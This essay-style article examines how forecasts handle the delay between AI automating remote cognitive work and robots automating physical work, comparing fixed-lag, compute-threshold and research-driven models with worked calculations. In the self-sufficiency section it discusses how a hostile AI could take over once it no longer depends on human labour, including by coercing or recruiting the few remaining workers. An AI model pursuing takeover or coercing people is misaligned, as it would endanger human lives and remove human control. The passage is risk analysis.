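# How forecasts treat robotics after AI automates cognitive work: a fixed delay or a product of AI research

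## What is the lag between cognitive and physical automation?

Many forecasters expect AI to take over computer work before physical work. Anyone who forecasts this needs a view on how long the lag between the two will be.

Cognitive automation is the point at which AI can do essentially all the work a person could do remotely at a computer, such as programming, accounting, engineering design and most of management. Physical automation is the point at which AI-directed machines can do essentially all manual work at a competitive cost. The lag is the time from cognitive automation to physical automation.

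Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI could speed up its own development, made the same distinction in the 80,000 Hours interview *How quickly AI could transform the world*. He expected that soon after AI had made the staff of the leading AI companies several times as productive, it would do everything they do, but he limited the claim to people who can work remotely from a computer.

Cognitive and physical automation may arrive at different dates. For example, an AI that can plan a battery factory could pick the site, draw the floor plan, size the transformers, write the control software and schedule the crews, all remotely. Somebody then has to pull the cable through the conduit, fit it to the terminals and find any loose connections. If no machine can do this for less than an electrician charges, the factory can only be built as fast as electricians can work, however good the plan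 is.

Builders of AI data centers already face a mild version of this problem. Scripps News' *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch* reports that 58% of construction firms surveyed for the Associated General Contractors of America's *2026 Workforce Survey Analysis* said data center projects increase competition for workers. It also reports that a hiring platform for the trades found that data center jobs pay about 32% more than other construction work. Georgia had more data center construction under way at the end of June than any other state, and AJC's *Data center build-out creates new stress test for Georgia construction firms* (2026) says a shortage of skilled tradespeople limits how quickly the projects there can be built. These findings don't measure the lag, since today's AI is far from cognitive automation and contractors also blame immigration enforcement for their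 shortages. But the mechanism is the same, because a shortage of trained workers holds back projects that have ample money and plans.

There is a serious argument that the lag, or at least its first part, will be close to zero. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, points out that operating a robot is a remote job. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated with them. An AI that can do every remote job can presumably do the operator's job too, and Binder concludes that hardware is not the bottleneck. He is right about control almost by definition if "all remote work" is read strictly to include operating robots.

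Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks, or about 1,000 hours of work. This assumes that the robot keeps pace with the worker and runs for those six weeks without expensive repairs. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, doubts this assumption. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a joint interview with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, he contrasts the human body, which can work for decades, with a prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repair after a few days.

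### Where the lag ends

Much of the apparent disagreement about the lag comes from forecasters timing different events. Some may measure the time until a prototype can do nearly any manual job in a demonstration, and others the time until there are enough robots to matter to the economy, say 100 million. Lee treats these as separate events and puts 10 to 20 years between them. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research organization Epoch AI, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Yann Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made roughly 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. At that rate, building 100 million would take more than 6,000 years, so any forecast of a large fleet depends on how fast output is expected to grow.

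Physical automation does not require humanoids, though they are a convenient unit for such counts. Binder expects most of the machines to be fixed arms along production lines, self-driving construction vehicles, and large and small wheeled or tracked units that carry a manipulator. Lee partly agrees. He thinks specialized machines will be cheaper for most tasks, but he expects them to cover 95% to 99% of a job and leave a person to carry the parts over and fix what breaks. A forecaster who counts specialized machines could therefore see rapid progress in robotics for years while automating essentially all manual work remained out of reach.

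An AI economy that needs no human hands at all is a still later end point. In a 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposes names for stages between a prototype and that economy. She asks what would happen to a sector's output if all the people vanished from it. In every major sector today, output would fall to zero. Tractors and combine harvesters multiply what a farmer can do, but they stand idle without people. A sector reaches what she calls adequacy when machines alone can produce something, however slowly. It reaches parity when losing the AIs would hurt output more than losing the people would. It reaches supremacy when output would rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner now only hinders the computer.

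Cotra applies these thresholds to AI research and to AI production, meaning the whole chain of chip factories, equipment makers and power plants behind AI systems. The gap between when AI research reaches a threshold and when AI production reaches it resembles the lag between cognitive and physical automation, but within one industry. She also warns that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the median forecast.

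The lag also depends on the starting point. AI may automate AI research before it automates the rest of remote work. A forecaster who measures from the automation of AI research will then report a longer lag than one who measures from the automation of all remote work, even if both expect capable robots in the same year.

### What fills the time

The lag has two main parts. The design lag is the time spent learning what robots to build and how to control them. The production lag is the time spent building enough robots once a workable design exists. The distinction matters because extra research can shorten the design lag more than the production lag. A million more researchers, human or artificial, might find a better hand or training method within months, but they cannot speed up a foundry by as much. Denain and Rivière separate the two by supposing that robot capabilities leap forward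 overnight and asking how long manufacturers would need to catch up.

Self-driving taxis illustrate the lag between designing a technology and scaling it up. Lee says Waymo basically has working self-driving technology. It will still take years for most taxis to become driverless, because Waymo has to build factories and win approval from regulators.

Permission and adoption are a third source of delay, because a regulator has to allow the machine and customers have to want it at its price. Lee's other example is Starship, a company whose sidewalk robots deliver lunches at four miles an hour. He looked at them about six years ago, thought they worked well and wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee cannot say exactly why, but he guesses it is some mixture of engineering for reliability, the human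 labor that maintenance takes, and thin margins. If he is right, a design that works in a demonstration may still need years of work before anyone wants a million of the machines.

Opinions on this third delay differ mainly by industry. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks will delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capabilities exist. Regulators mostly leave that industry alone, its managers like new technology, and an AI company can try to take over the work of a supplier that is too slow. These reasons apply poorly to hospitals or private homes. Binder argues more broadly that a state that bans the robots will see factories built in neighboring states and will always be tempted to allow them. This is a reason to think regulation cannot stop automation permanently, but it is little help in estimating whether the delay in a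 given country will be two years or fifteen.

The parts of the lag can overlap, so adding them up can overstate the total. Suppose the design lag is four years and the production lag is six. If factories wait for a finished design, the total lag is ten years. If they start making usable bodies two years before the control software is ready, it is eight. Cotra leans toward expecting this kind of overlap, because she thinks today's humanoids are limited more by their software than by their bodies, so new software could make the robots that companies build now useful. If Lee is right about hands and joints, many of those early robots will be unusable, and production will start from closer to zero usable robots.

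### Assumed and derived lags

Economists call a quantity exogenous when the modeler sets it directly, and endogenous when the model calculates it from other quantities. For example, someone planning a drive to work can assume it will take 30 minutes, which makes the time exogenous, or use a navigation app that calculates it from the distance and traffic, which makes it endogenous. If the city opens a new road, the app's estimate falls, but the assumed time stays at 30 minutes.

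The diary entry may still be the better forecast. If she has made the drive for ten years, her 30 minutes reflect that experience with school buses and parking, while the app may have poor data on both. An endogenous figure also depends on exogenous ones, such as the app's estimated speed for each road. So a derived lag is not necessarily more accurate than an assumed one, but it does respond to changes elsewhere in the model.

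Models of the lag come in three structures.

- In a fixed-lag model, the lag, or the pace of robotics, is an assumption that nothing else in the model can change.
- In a compute-threshold model, AI automates physical tasks once effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it) passes a higher threshold than cognitive tasks need.
- In a research-driven model, robotics improves through research effort, and AI supplies part of that effort.

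The three kinds of model predict different lags if AI progress after cognitive automation is much faster than the forecaster expected. In a fixed-lag model, the lag stays the same. In a compute-threshold model, it shrinks because effective compute reaches the higher threshold sooner. In a research-driven model, it also shrinks, but by an amount that depends on how much of robotics research AI can do and how quickly the easy improvements run out.

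Many forecasters don't write down a model, but their reasoning usually leans toward one of these structures. Lee argues from the record of robots taking longer than people hoped, which is close to assuming a fixed lag. Cotra's argument is research-driven. She expects automated AI research to produce systems that learn new skills, including operating robots, from orders of magnitude less data than current systems need. She thinks the main remaining work would then be deploying the AI and manufacturing enough machines for it to operate. Her argument therefore implies a much shorter design lag but leaves most of the production lag in place.

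### What depends on the length

For workers, the lag is roughly the period in which manual skills stay scarce but office skills do not. Whether it lasts three years or thirty could affect an electrician's decision to train an apprentice. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers in the early years, and thinks it plausible that more people would work in factories while the boom lasted.

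The lag also determines when economic growth can stop being limited by the supply of workers. Factories today need people to run them, and people can't be manufactured. Binder used US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to work out how fast an economy could expand if machines did all the labor, including making more machines. He found that physical output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. He assumed full physical automation, which cognitive automation alone does not bring about, so a long lag would postpone most of this faster growth.

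Binder argues that production can still grow a lot if a few manual tasks resist automation. If people must still do one task in twenty, everyone can move into that task, and production can grow twentyfold before labor runs short again. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that people can switch tasks. Boyd Worsham, who heads the training body that helped run the contractors' survey, told AJC that the big data center sites overwhelm recruits who have never worked on a construction job. Retraining accountants as electricians would also take up part of the lag.

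Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) defines the point at which AI systems would no longer depend on people. A self-sufficient AI population is a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. It would have to repair its own buildings and power supply, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and etch the wafers into chips. Cotra thinks such a population is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median forecast is fifty years.

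The definition depends on what people have deployed as well as on what AI could do. If humans were still building and maintaining the power plants on the day they vanished, an AI capable of running everything might not have enough robots in place to keep the grid running. Cotra considers this an advantage of the definition. She expects companies to automate their own production as soon as they can, and anyone who doubts that has a substantive disagreement with her about the future.

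Cotra chose self-sufficiency as the milestone because she studies whether AI systems could take over the world. A hostile AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. Coefficient Giving, which called for more work on robotics in a research note, makes the related point that current AI systems are limited by their need for human hands. A long lag would prolong the protection this dependence gives people, but the protection would weaken well before AI became fully self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that sustaining the present AI population takes tens of millions of people. If robots reduced that to a few thousand, a hostile system could try to coerce or recruit them. Lee doubts the number will fall that low for a long time, because the remaining tasks are scattered. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile.

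AI could also continue to depend on people after capable robots arrive. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the chip factories, because so much of the knowledge is held by people who know which setting a particular machine needs. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on that knowledge by then because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could recover the rest by trial and error.

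## How does a model with a fixed delay work?

The simplest way to date physical automation is to forecast cognitive automation and add a number of years, L:

date of physical automation = date of cognitive automation + L

Suppose a forecaster expects cognitive automation in 2032 and sets the delay, L, at ten years, measured to a large fleet of robots rather than a prototype. Physical automation then comes in 2042. If cognitive automation arrives in 2029 instead, physical automation comes in 2039. Nothing that happens between the two dates changes the delay, so if a million AI researchers started work on robots in 2032, or investors put in ten times as much money, the forecast would still be 2042. More researchers or money can change the forecast only by bringing cognitive automation forward.

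L need not be a single number. A forecaster might give 5, 10 and 20 years equal odds, and the model would still have a fixed lag if those odds didn't depend on how fast AI progressed. Suppose the standard deviation is four years for the date of cognitive automation and six years for the lag. If the two are independent, the standard deviation for the date of physical automation is the square root of 4² + 6², or about seven years. If the lag tends to be shorter when cognitive automation comes earlier, with a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is nearly nine years. A forecaster who wrongly assumes independence in that case will give too little weight to very early and very late dates for physical automation.

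### Separate trends for AI and robotics

Another version replaces the number of years with a rate of progress. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, puts the doubling time at about two years for AI chips' computing power per dollar and a year or less for the efficiency of AI algorithms. Its guess for robot technology is one to four years. If algorithmic efficiency doubles exactly once a year, the two AI trends together double effective compute per dollar every eight months. Over five years, effective compute per dollar would grow by a factor of about 180, while robot technology would improve by a factor of 2.4 to 32.

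To get a date from such a trend, a forecaster also has to decide how much better robots need to be. If they must improve by a factor F and they double every d years, then

years until physical automation = d × log₂F

Nobody knows F. As an illustration, if F is 32, or five doublings, robots will be good enough in five years at the fast end of the guess and in 20 years at the slow end. If cognitive automation is six years away, the lag is zero at the fast end, because robots will be good enough a year before it arrives, and 14 years at the slow end.

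This version fixes the date of capable robots, so the lag depends on when cognitive automation arrives. If cognitive automation came three years sooner, the slow robots would still take 20 years, and the lag would grow from 14 years to 17. With a constant L, the robots would also come three years sooner. Someone who believes robotics follows its own trend should therefore expect faster AI progress to lengthen the lag.

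The guess of one to four years may be too fast. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025), the neuroscientist Konrad Kording and the labor economist Ioana Marinescu report that the average price of an industrial robot, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025. At that rate, the price halves roughly every 13 years, and the five doublings would take 65 years. The price understates progress, since a robot bought in 2025 can do more than one bought in 1995. But the figures come from a 2021 publication by the investment firm ARK, so the last few years of the decline were a projection. Kording and Marinescu also think robot prices follow a power law, in which each halving takes longer than the last, which would mean that no constant doubling time is right.

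Forethought keeps robotics on a separate trend only for a time. It uses the comparison to argue that rapid industrial growth will start later than rapid AI progress and be slower at first. In its account, robots then become easier to make as factories produce more of them.

### Models in which people keep doing the physical work

Some economic models leave physical work to people for the whole period they cover, which amounts to setting L beyond the end of the model. Matthew Barnett did this in an article for Epoch AI, because he wanted to know how much the economy would grow if AI automated remote work and nothing else. He had GPT-4o label the tasks in O*NET, a database of occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor, and it classed about 34% of them as remote. He then combined remote and in-person work with a standard equation, the constant-elasticity production function:

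Y = A[aR^ρ + (1 − a)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is output, R is remote work, N is in-person work, a is the weight on remote work (0.34) and A is general productivity. The number ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. Output has a ceiling if σ is below 1, however much remote work AI supplies, but not if σ is above 1.

Barnett multiplied remote work by 100 to 1,000 and assumed that about half of the displaced remote workers would move to in-person jobs. With σ at 0.5, GDP roughly doubles. With σ at 10, his equation gives about 30-fold GDP growth if remote work increases 100-fold, and about 300-fold growth if it increases 1,000-fold.

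Moving half the remote workers to in-person work raises the amount of in-person work by about a quarter, to 1.26 times its old level. In the pessimistic case, σ is 0.5 and ρ is −1, so the remote term shrinks toward zero as R grows. Output then approaches a ceiling of 1.26 ÷ 0.66, or 1.9 times its starting level, and another thousandfold increase in AI would add almost nothing.

Barnett thinks the optimistic case is more likely, mainly because of evidence from the pandemic. Roughly a third of US workers shifted to remote work in 2020, and GDP fell by only about 9% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of that year. But the tasks that went online were the easiest to do online. Substitution gets harder once firms have made the easy changes, so the shift is weak evidence about whether remote work could replace the rest, and even weaker evidence about a thousandfold increase. The doubling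 is better supported than the tenfold growth, though Barnett's value of 0.5 is only a guess at a lower bound, borrowed from studies of food and other goods.

Kording and Marinescu use the same kind of equation to combine a physical sector, P, with an intelligence sector, I:

Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ)

People and machines produce physical output, P. People and AI produce intelligence output, I, with AI taking over a growing share of the tasks. The weight τ measures the importance of the physical sector, which covers all work that requires a physical presence, including surgery and classroom teaching. The model uses 0.6 for σ, an estimate of how easily US manufacturers substitute capital for labor. Because σ is below 1, total output levels off if AI keeps growing and physical output does not, a result called intelligence saturation.

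The baseline simulation holds the amount of AI and physical capital constant while AI automates more tasks. Wages rise at first, because AI makes everyone more productive, and then fall as former office workers crowd into physical jobs. In other runs, AI automates all intelligence tasks over five years while the stock of AI grows. If that stock doubles every six months, wages rise quickly and level off. If it doubles every 24 months, wages rise more slowly but don't fall. With the slower growth and σ at 1.33, wages fall before automation is complete and grow without limit afterwards.

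The baseline's rise and fall in wages deserves little confidence as a forecast. Kording and Marinescu chose two of the baseline weights to illustrate that pattern, and wages rise throughout when they raise τ from 0.20 to 0.35. The leveling off of output depends less on such choices, because it follows from any σ below 1 as long as physical output stays fixed.

Physical output might not stay fixed. Kording and Marinescu list as a limitation their assumption that capital cannot profitably replace labor in the physical sector. They justify it by noting that robots get cheaper much more slowly than AI does. They make the same case for general readers in *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, arguing that smarter controllers can improve a production line but robots and assembly equipment aren't doubling in capability every six months. That is true today, but it doesn't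 show how fast robots would improve once AI was doing the engineering.

A model with a fixed delay can account for robots taking over some physical tasks by moving those tasks into the machine sector, without changing its equations. But the modeler then has to specify how quickly tasks move, which is what a forecast of the delay is supposed to provide.

Physical output could also grow a lot with people still doing the work. Forethought estimates that AI-directed human labor could raise it about tenfold. Sensors and real-time advice would roughly double what each manual worker produces. Better planning would triple output by bringing average firms up to the level of top firms, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again. The factor of three looks generous, since top firms may have better equipment as well as better managers. But even a tripling of physical output would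 triple the ceiling on output, because the two are proportional.

Both models also leave out the effect of wages on the incentive to build robots. If workers in Barnett's pessimistic case earn what an extra hour of their work adds to output, pay for in-person work rises about 2.3-fold, and in-person workers collect nearly all of the economy's income. A robot that could do their jobs would then be worth far more than it is now, which would presumably attract investment. Barnett's article covers only what automating remote work would do by itself, so the omission isn't a mistake there, but this incentive makes "people keep doing the physical work" a poor long-range forecast.

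### Lee's case for a long delay

Lee expects a long lag because robots have so far taken longer than promised. In their 2026 exchange, he and Cotra disagree about how much that experience should count. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is 50 years. He puts the chance of it within 20 years at less than 10% and the chance that it never happens at 10% or 20%.

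Lee allows 10 to 20 years between a prototype and a mass fleet. Subtracting that from his median leaves a long design stage, with 30 to 40 years before the prototype exists. He doesn't do this subtraction himself, and it is rough, because self-sufficiency takes more than a large fleet. Still, most of his delay seems to fall in the design stage, which is the part that extra research is most likely to shorten.

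Lee thinks research might not shorten the delay much, because the human body may be hard to match in the way birds have been. Airplanes outdo birds in some respects, but nobody is close to building a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. Similarly, the body's cells repair themselves and a cut finger heals, and manufacturers have no equivalent in steel and plastic. Lee thinks enough smart AI would probably find a way eventually, but it might need a different kind of technology that takes decades to develop.

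Cotra replies that companies are already trying to automate physical work and software in parallel. On this view, much of the work on robots will be done before cognitive automation arrives, so the lag after that could be short even if robotics takes a long time overall. She also expects robots to follow the path of language models. Developers first automated narrow skills such as arithmetic and chess one at a time, then got coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time by training on a very broad range of material.

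Different evidence would also change Cotra's and Lee's minds. Cotra would expect a longer wait for robots if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years. Lee would expect a shorter one if humanoids improved faster than he expects in number, capability, cost and ease of repair. His list includes only facts about robots and leaves out faster progress in AI research, as one would expect from someone who thinks the delay is more or less fixed.

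### Were those robots short of intelligence?

Lee's main precedents for the lag are Starship's delivery robots and self-driving cars. If progress on these was slow mainly because the companies lacked good software or engineers' time, cognitive automation would remove the cause, and those delays would be a poor guide to the future lag.

Waymo has had both kinds of delay. Ten years ago, Lee says, its software handled 99% of cases correctly, and people tried to extrapolate to when it would handle 99.99%, which proved very hard to predict. This delay came from a shortage of intelligence, since the cars' bodies worked but their software wasn't good enough. An AI that could do all remote work, including operating vehicles from a distance, would not need to repeat that decade. Waymo's current delay is over factories and permits. An AI could draw up the plans and fill in the forms, but it couldn't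 build the factories or make the regulator's decision.

Starship is harder to classify. Lee thinks its hardware needed no major breakthrough, and AI would help more with some of the causes he suspects are behind its delays than with others.

- Making the robots more reliable and easier to repair takes engineers' time, which AI could supply. It also takes testing. An AI might redesign a wheel bearing in an afternoon, but somebody still has to run the bearing until it fails.
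- Maintenance takes human labor, and this would remain a constraint until robots could maintain each other.
- Delivering lunch has thin margins. More intelligence could lower the costs a little, but the larger point is that other robots might do much more valuable work.

Clara Collier, who moderated the exchange, suggested to Lee that running a chip factory without people should be worth far more than delivering sandwiches. Lee wasn't sure, because if workers don't limit a factory's output, replacing them saves only their wages. Cotra answered that the gain would come from building more factories. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but he suspected that the scarce input was expertise that Taiwanese engineers find hard to write down. If he is right, chip factories are constrained at least partly by a shortage of knowledge rather than labor, and AI might relieve that shortage.

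Durability is a better argument for a long delay. Lee points out that once production of a good takes off, one can calculate how much its cost will fall each time output doubles. He sees no comparable curve for making robots last longer, and a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor is not viable at any scale. Faster thinking helps engineers redesign the parts that fail, but testing whether a machine lasts five years is slow unless they can find a reliable way to speed up the wear.

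Lee also picked two technologies that he knew had been slow. Forethought was selective too, listing solar panels, smartphones and electric cars as physical goods whose numbers doubled about every two years while demand was high. These cases are better evidence that production, approval and testing take several years than that design takes several decades.

### Reading a lag off two forecasts

A forecaster can also imply a lag by giving separate dates for two events. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, has separate questions on the first "weakly general" AI and the first "general" AI. The years between the two forecast dates could be read as the wait for robots, though they may not measure it.

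The weaker question, on Metaculus, used to be titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*. A single system can meet its criteria without a robot by passing a Turing test at the level of a now-dated prize, resolving ambiguous pronouns, scoring well on the math section of the SAT and exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

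The other question has tougher criteria. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, lists a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio among them. Another is a robotics test, in which the system must assemble a scale model of a Ferrari, given suitable hardware and written instructions.

In August 2025, the median forecast for general AI was July 2032, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020). By the end of October, the median had moved to June 2033, and the middle half of forecasts ran from October 2028 to June 2045, according to figures shown beside a related question by Anthony (2020). In June 2026, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was June 2028, five years before the June 2033 median for general AI, though the two medians were recorded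 almost eight months apart.

An older reading, in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, put the median for weakly general AI at October 2027 and the median for general AI at July 2032, a gap of four years and nine months. In the later figures, the first median is about eight months later and the second about eleven. With a strictly fixed delay, both would have moved by the same amount. But the general AI median moved eleven months in less than three months of 2025, so a difference of about three months could easily be noise.

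The gap is a poor measure of the lag between cognitive and physical automation. It starts too early, because an AI could pass the first set of tests and still be unable to do most remote jobs. It also ends too early, because a prototype could assemble one model car before robots are cheap or numerous. The second question is also harder in ways unrelated to robots.

Even with perfect definitions, the difference between two medians is not the median lag. Imagine three equally likely futures, in which the first event happens in 2026, 2028 or 2030. The second happens in 2031, 2032 or 2040. The medians are 2028 and 2032, four years apart. The median lag depends on which dates go together:

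| First event | Second event, case A | Lag in A | Second event, case B | Lag in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2040 | 14 years | 2032 | 6 years |
| 2028 | 2031 | 3 years | 2040 | 12 years |
| 2030 | 2032 | 2 years | 2031 | 1 year |
| Median | 2032 | 3 years | 2032 | 6 years |

A website that published only the two sets of dates would show the same thing in both cases. Subtracting one average date from the other does give the average lag (6.3 years in both A and B), but Metaculus reports medians, and its long tail of late forecasts would make an average unstable.

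It is better to ask forecasters for the lag directly. Metaculus has done this for a different pair of events, the first weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. In the older reading, the answer was 42 months. The median dates for weakly general and general AI were 57 months apart at the time, so simple subtraction would put superintelligence more than a year before general AI, which must be able to put together a toy car. Some forecasters may believe this, but it is at least as likely that different people answered the two questions or that the subtraction is misleading.

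### When a fixed delay is a reasonable choice

A fixed delay makes sense for steps that take about the same time however much intelligence goes into them. Concrete has to cure, a regulator may require a year of operating data, and a five-year warranty is risky to offer until some machines have run for a long time. Someone forecasting the first year or two after a working design could reasonably give these steps fixed durations and let the rest of the model vary.

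A fixed delay also makes sense when robotics is not the subject. Barnett left progress in robotics out of his model, which let him isolate the effect of automating remote work. An economist studying office jobs over the next five years probably loses little by doing the same.

A third case is when the modeler doesn't have good estimates of the values needed to derive the lag, such as how much harder each improvement in robotics is than the last. The modeler may then do better to assume a wide range of delays, say 3 to 30 years, than to calculate a precise answer from guesses. The range should be wide enough to include the possibility that AI greatly speeds up robotics.

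A model with a fixed delay assumes that faster AI progress would not shorten the delay, so forecasters can't use it to find out whether that is true. They can check whether they agree with the assumption by imagining that a hundred times as many capable researchers start work on robots the day after cognitive automation. If that would change their date for physical automation, a fixed delay is the wrong choice for their forecast.

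## What if physical tasks simply need more computing power?

The simplest way for a forecast to let faster AI progress shorten the lag is to assume that physical work needs more computing power than cognitive work. On this view, AI will learn to draft contracts first and to fit pipes later, once enough computing power is available. The usual argument for this ranking is Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's 1988 observation that things people do without effort, such as seeing, can take far more computation than things they find hard, such as arithmetic.

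Models of this kind measure progress in effective compute, which grows with better algorithms as well as more chips. The usual unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. If a new training method gets the same result with half as many operations, the effective compute of every existing chip doubles. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which describes a model of AI and economic growth, cites studies in which the computing power needed to reach a given benchmark score halves every 9 to 16 months. At that pace, effective compute on a fixed set of chips grows 1.7- to 2.5-fold a year.

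### The lag as a ratio of thresholds

Suppose effective compute starts at C₀ and grows at a continuous rate g, so that after t years it is C₀e^(gt). AI can do cognitive tasks once effective compute reaches T, and physical tasks once it reaches k times T. Then

years until cognitive automation = ln(T/C₀)/g

years until physical automation = ln(kT/C₀)/g = ln(T/C₀)/g + ln(k)/g

and the lag is the difference, ln(k)/g.

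The lag doesn't depend on T or C₀, so a forecaster could be badly wrong about the date of cognitive automation and still be right about the lag. The modeler sets the ratio k, and the number of years then depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows twice as fast, the lag halves.

Mistakes about k matter less, because the lag grows only with the logarithm of k. Overestimating k tenfold adds 2.3/g years to the estimated lag. That is more than a decade if effective compute grows 22% a year (g = 0.2), but less than a year and a half if it grows fivefold a year. If the growth rate changes over time, the lag ends once effective compute has grown by a factor of k since cognitive automation.

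### An 81-year lag and a 10-year lag

Marc Bara of ESADE Business School works through an example in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025). He starts from a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which AI can do any work given enough computing power, so the share of income that goes to workers eventually falls to zero. Bara splits the work into cognitive and physical tasks and makes the physical ones much more expensive to automate. The amount of a task that people and machines complete is

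X = L + Q/α

where L is human labor, Q is the computing power devoted to the task, and α is the computing power that replaces one hour of human work.

In the example, α is 10¹⁴ FLOP for cognitive work and 10²¹ for physical work, and the economy has a billion hours of labor a year. AI can therefore replace all the cognitive labor when the world has 10²³ FLOP a year, and all the physical labor at 10³⁰. Computing power starts at 10²² and grows at a rate of 0.2 a year:

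cognitive automation: ln(10²³/10²²)/0.2 = 11.5 years

physical automation: ln(10³⁰/10²²)/0.2 = 92.1 years

The ratio k is 10²¹/10¹⁴, or 10 million. Its natural logarithm is 16.1, and dividing that by g, which is 0.2, gives a lag of 81 years. If computing power grew fivefold a year instead, g would be 1.61 and the lag would be 10 years.

Growth of 22% a year is very slow for effective compute. Bara applies it to computing power alone and holds α constant, which leaves out better algorithms entirely. Fivefold is about the pace that Tom Davidson expects at first for the largest AI training run in his Full Takeoff Model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023. He expects it to fall to about 2.5-fold a year once that run can no longer take a growing share of the world's chips. This is only a rough guide to Bara's case, because Bara's thresholds concern the computing power needed to run AI workers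 rather than to train them. The choice still matters a great deal:

| Ratio k | Lag at 22% growth a year | Lag at 2.5-fold growth a year | Lag at fivefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 46 years | 10 years | 6 years |
| 10 million | 81 years | 18 years | 10 years |

### Where the ten million comes from

Bara calls his parameters rough estimates. In his introduction, he puts reasoning by language models at 10¹¹ to 10¹³ FLOP per second, and real-time robot tasks such as handling objects at 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸. Over an hour, the cognitive range starts at about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and the physical range ends at about 4 × 10²¹. The example uses a value just below the bottom of the cognitive range and one near the top of the physical range. With these ranges, k could be anywhere from 100 to 10 million.

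The top of the physical range looks too high. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, the full account of his model, uses 10¹⁵ FLOP per second as a standard median estimate for the whole human brain, which does much more than control two hands. A robot's algorithms might be a thousand times less efficient than a brain, but better algorithms could then close much of the gap. If no physical task needs more computing power than a human brain, k is at most 10,000 under Bara's ranges.

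The dates in the example are less reliable than the lag. Bara's introduction puts the world's AI computing capacity at about 10²² FLOP per second, but the example starts from 10²² FLOP per year. A year has about 32 million seconds, so the starting point should be roughly 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP per year, which *GATE* also cites as an upper estimate. With that correction, the world passed the cognitive threshold 75 years ago and will pass the physical one in about six years.

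Correcting the labor supply moves the dates in the opposite direction. A billion hours is a year's work for half a million full-time employees, while the world's labor force is about 3.6 billion people. Using the actual labor force would raise both thresholds about 7,000-fold and delay both dates by 44 years. Neither correction changes the 81-year lag, because each moves both dates by the same amount.

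Bara also considers essential physical tasks for which α is infinite, meaning no amount of computing power can automate them. The lag then never ends, and in his example workers keep half of all income forever. But people do these tasks with brains of finite computing power, so an infinite α is hard to defend as a claim about computation. It makes more sense as a claim about limits on energy or machinery, which the model would need to represent separately.

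### A separate threshold for every task

Using a single k means treating all physical work as equally hard. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh avoid this in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) by breaking work into very small tasks and ranking them by the computing power a machine needs for each. Adding up a spreadsheet ranks near the bottom, and walking on two legs over uneven ground ranks much higher. People can do all the tasks, but machines can do only those below a threshold called the automation index. The baseline model focuses on cognitive tasks, and an extension models cognitive and physical tasks explicitly.

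With a ranking like this, the lag depends on the hardest physical tasks that the forecaster counts. Suppose 90% of physical tasks need 100 times the effective compute of cognitive work and the other 10% need 10 million times. If effective compute grows fivefold a year, AI can do most physical work three years after cognitive automation and the rest after ten. Two forecasters who agree on these numbers could still report lags of three and ten years if one counts only the easier 90% of tasks and the other counts them all.

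If there is no limit to how much computing power a task can require, full automation never arrives. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, a burst of automation, such as AI quickly taking over cognitive jobs, is followed by a long tail of harder tasks. Wages collapse at first because there is too much labor for the remaining tasks. Capital then accumulates until labor is scarce again, and wages rise along with output. A long delay in automating physical work could therefore be bad for manual workers at first but much better for them later.

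The index in the baseline grows at a constant rate that Korinek and Suh choose. Investors can build more machines for tasks already below the index, but they can't make the index rise faster. More investment therefore doesn't shorten the lag, just as it wouldn't shorten a fixed delay.

### Two larger models, neither with a robotics sector

Davidson's model lets AI speed up the growth of effective compute. He asks how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. His best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, the first level would take a training run of 10³² FLOP and the second 10³⁶, or 10,000 times as much. In a simple version where effective compute grows about threefold a year, crossing that gap takes eight years. This is the ln(k)/g calculation applied to two thresholds within cognitive work.

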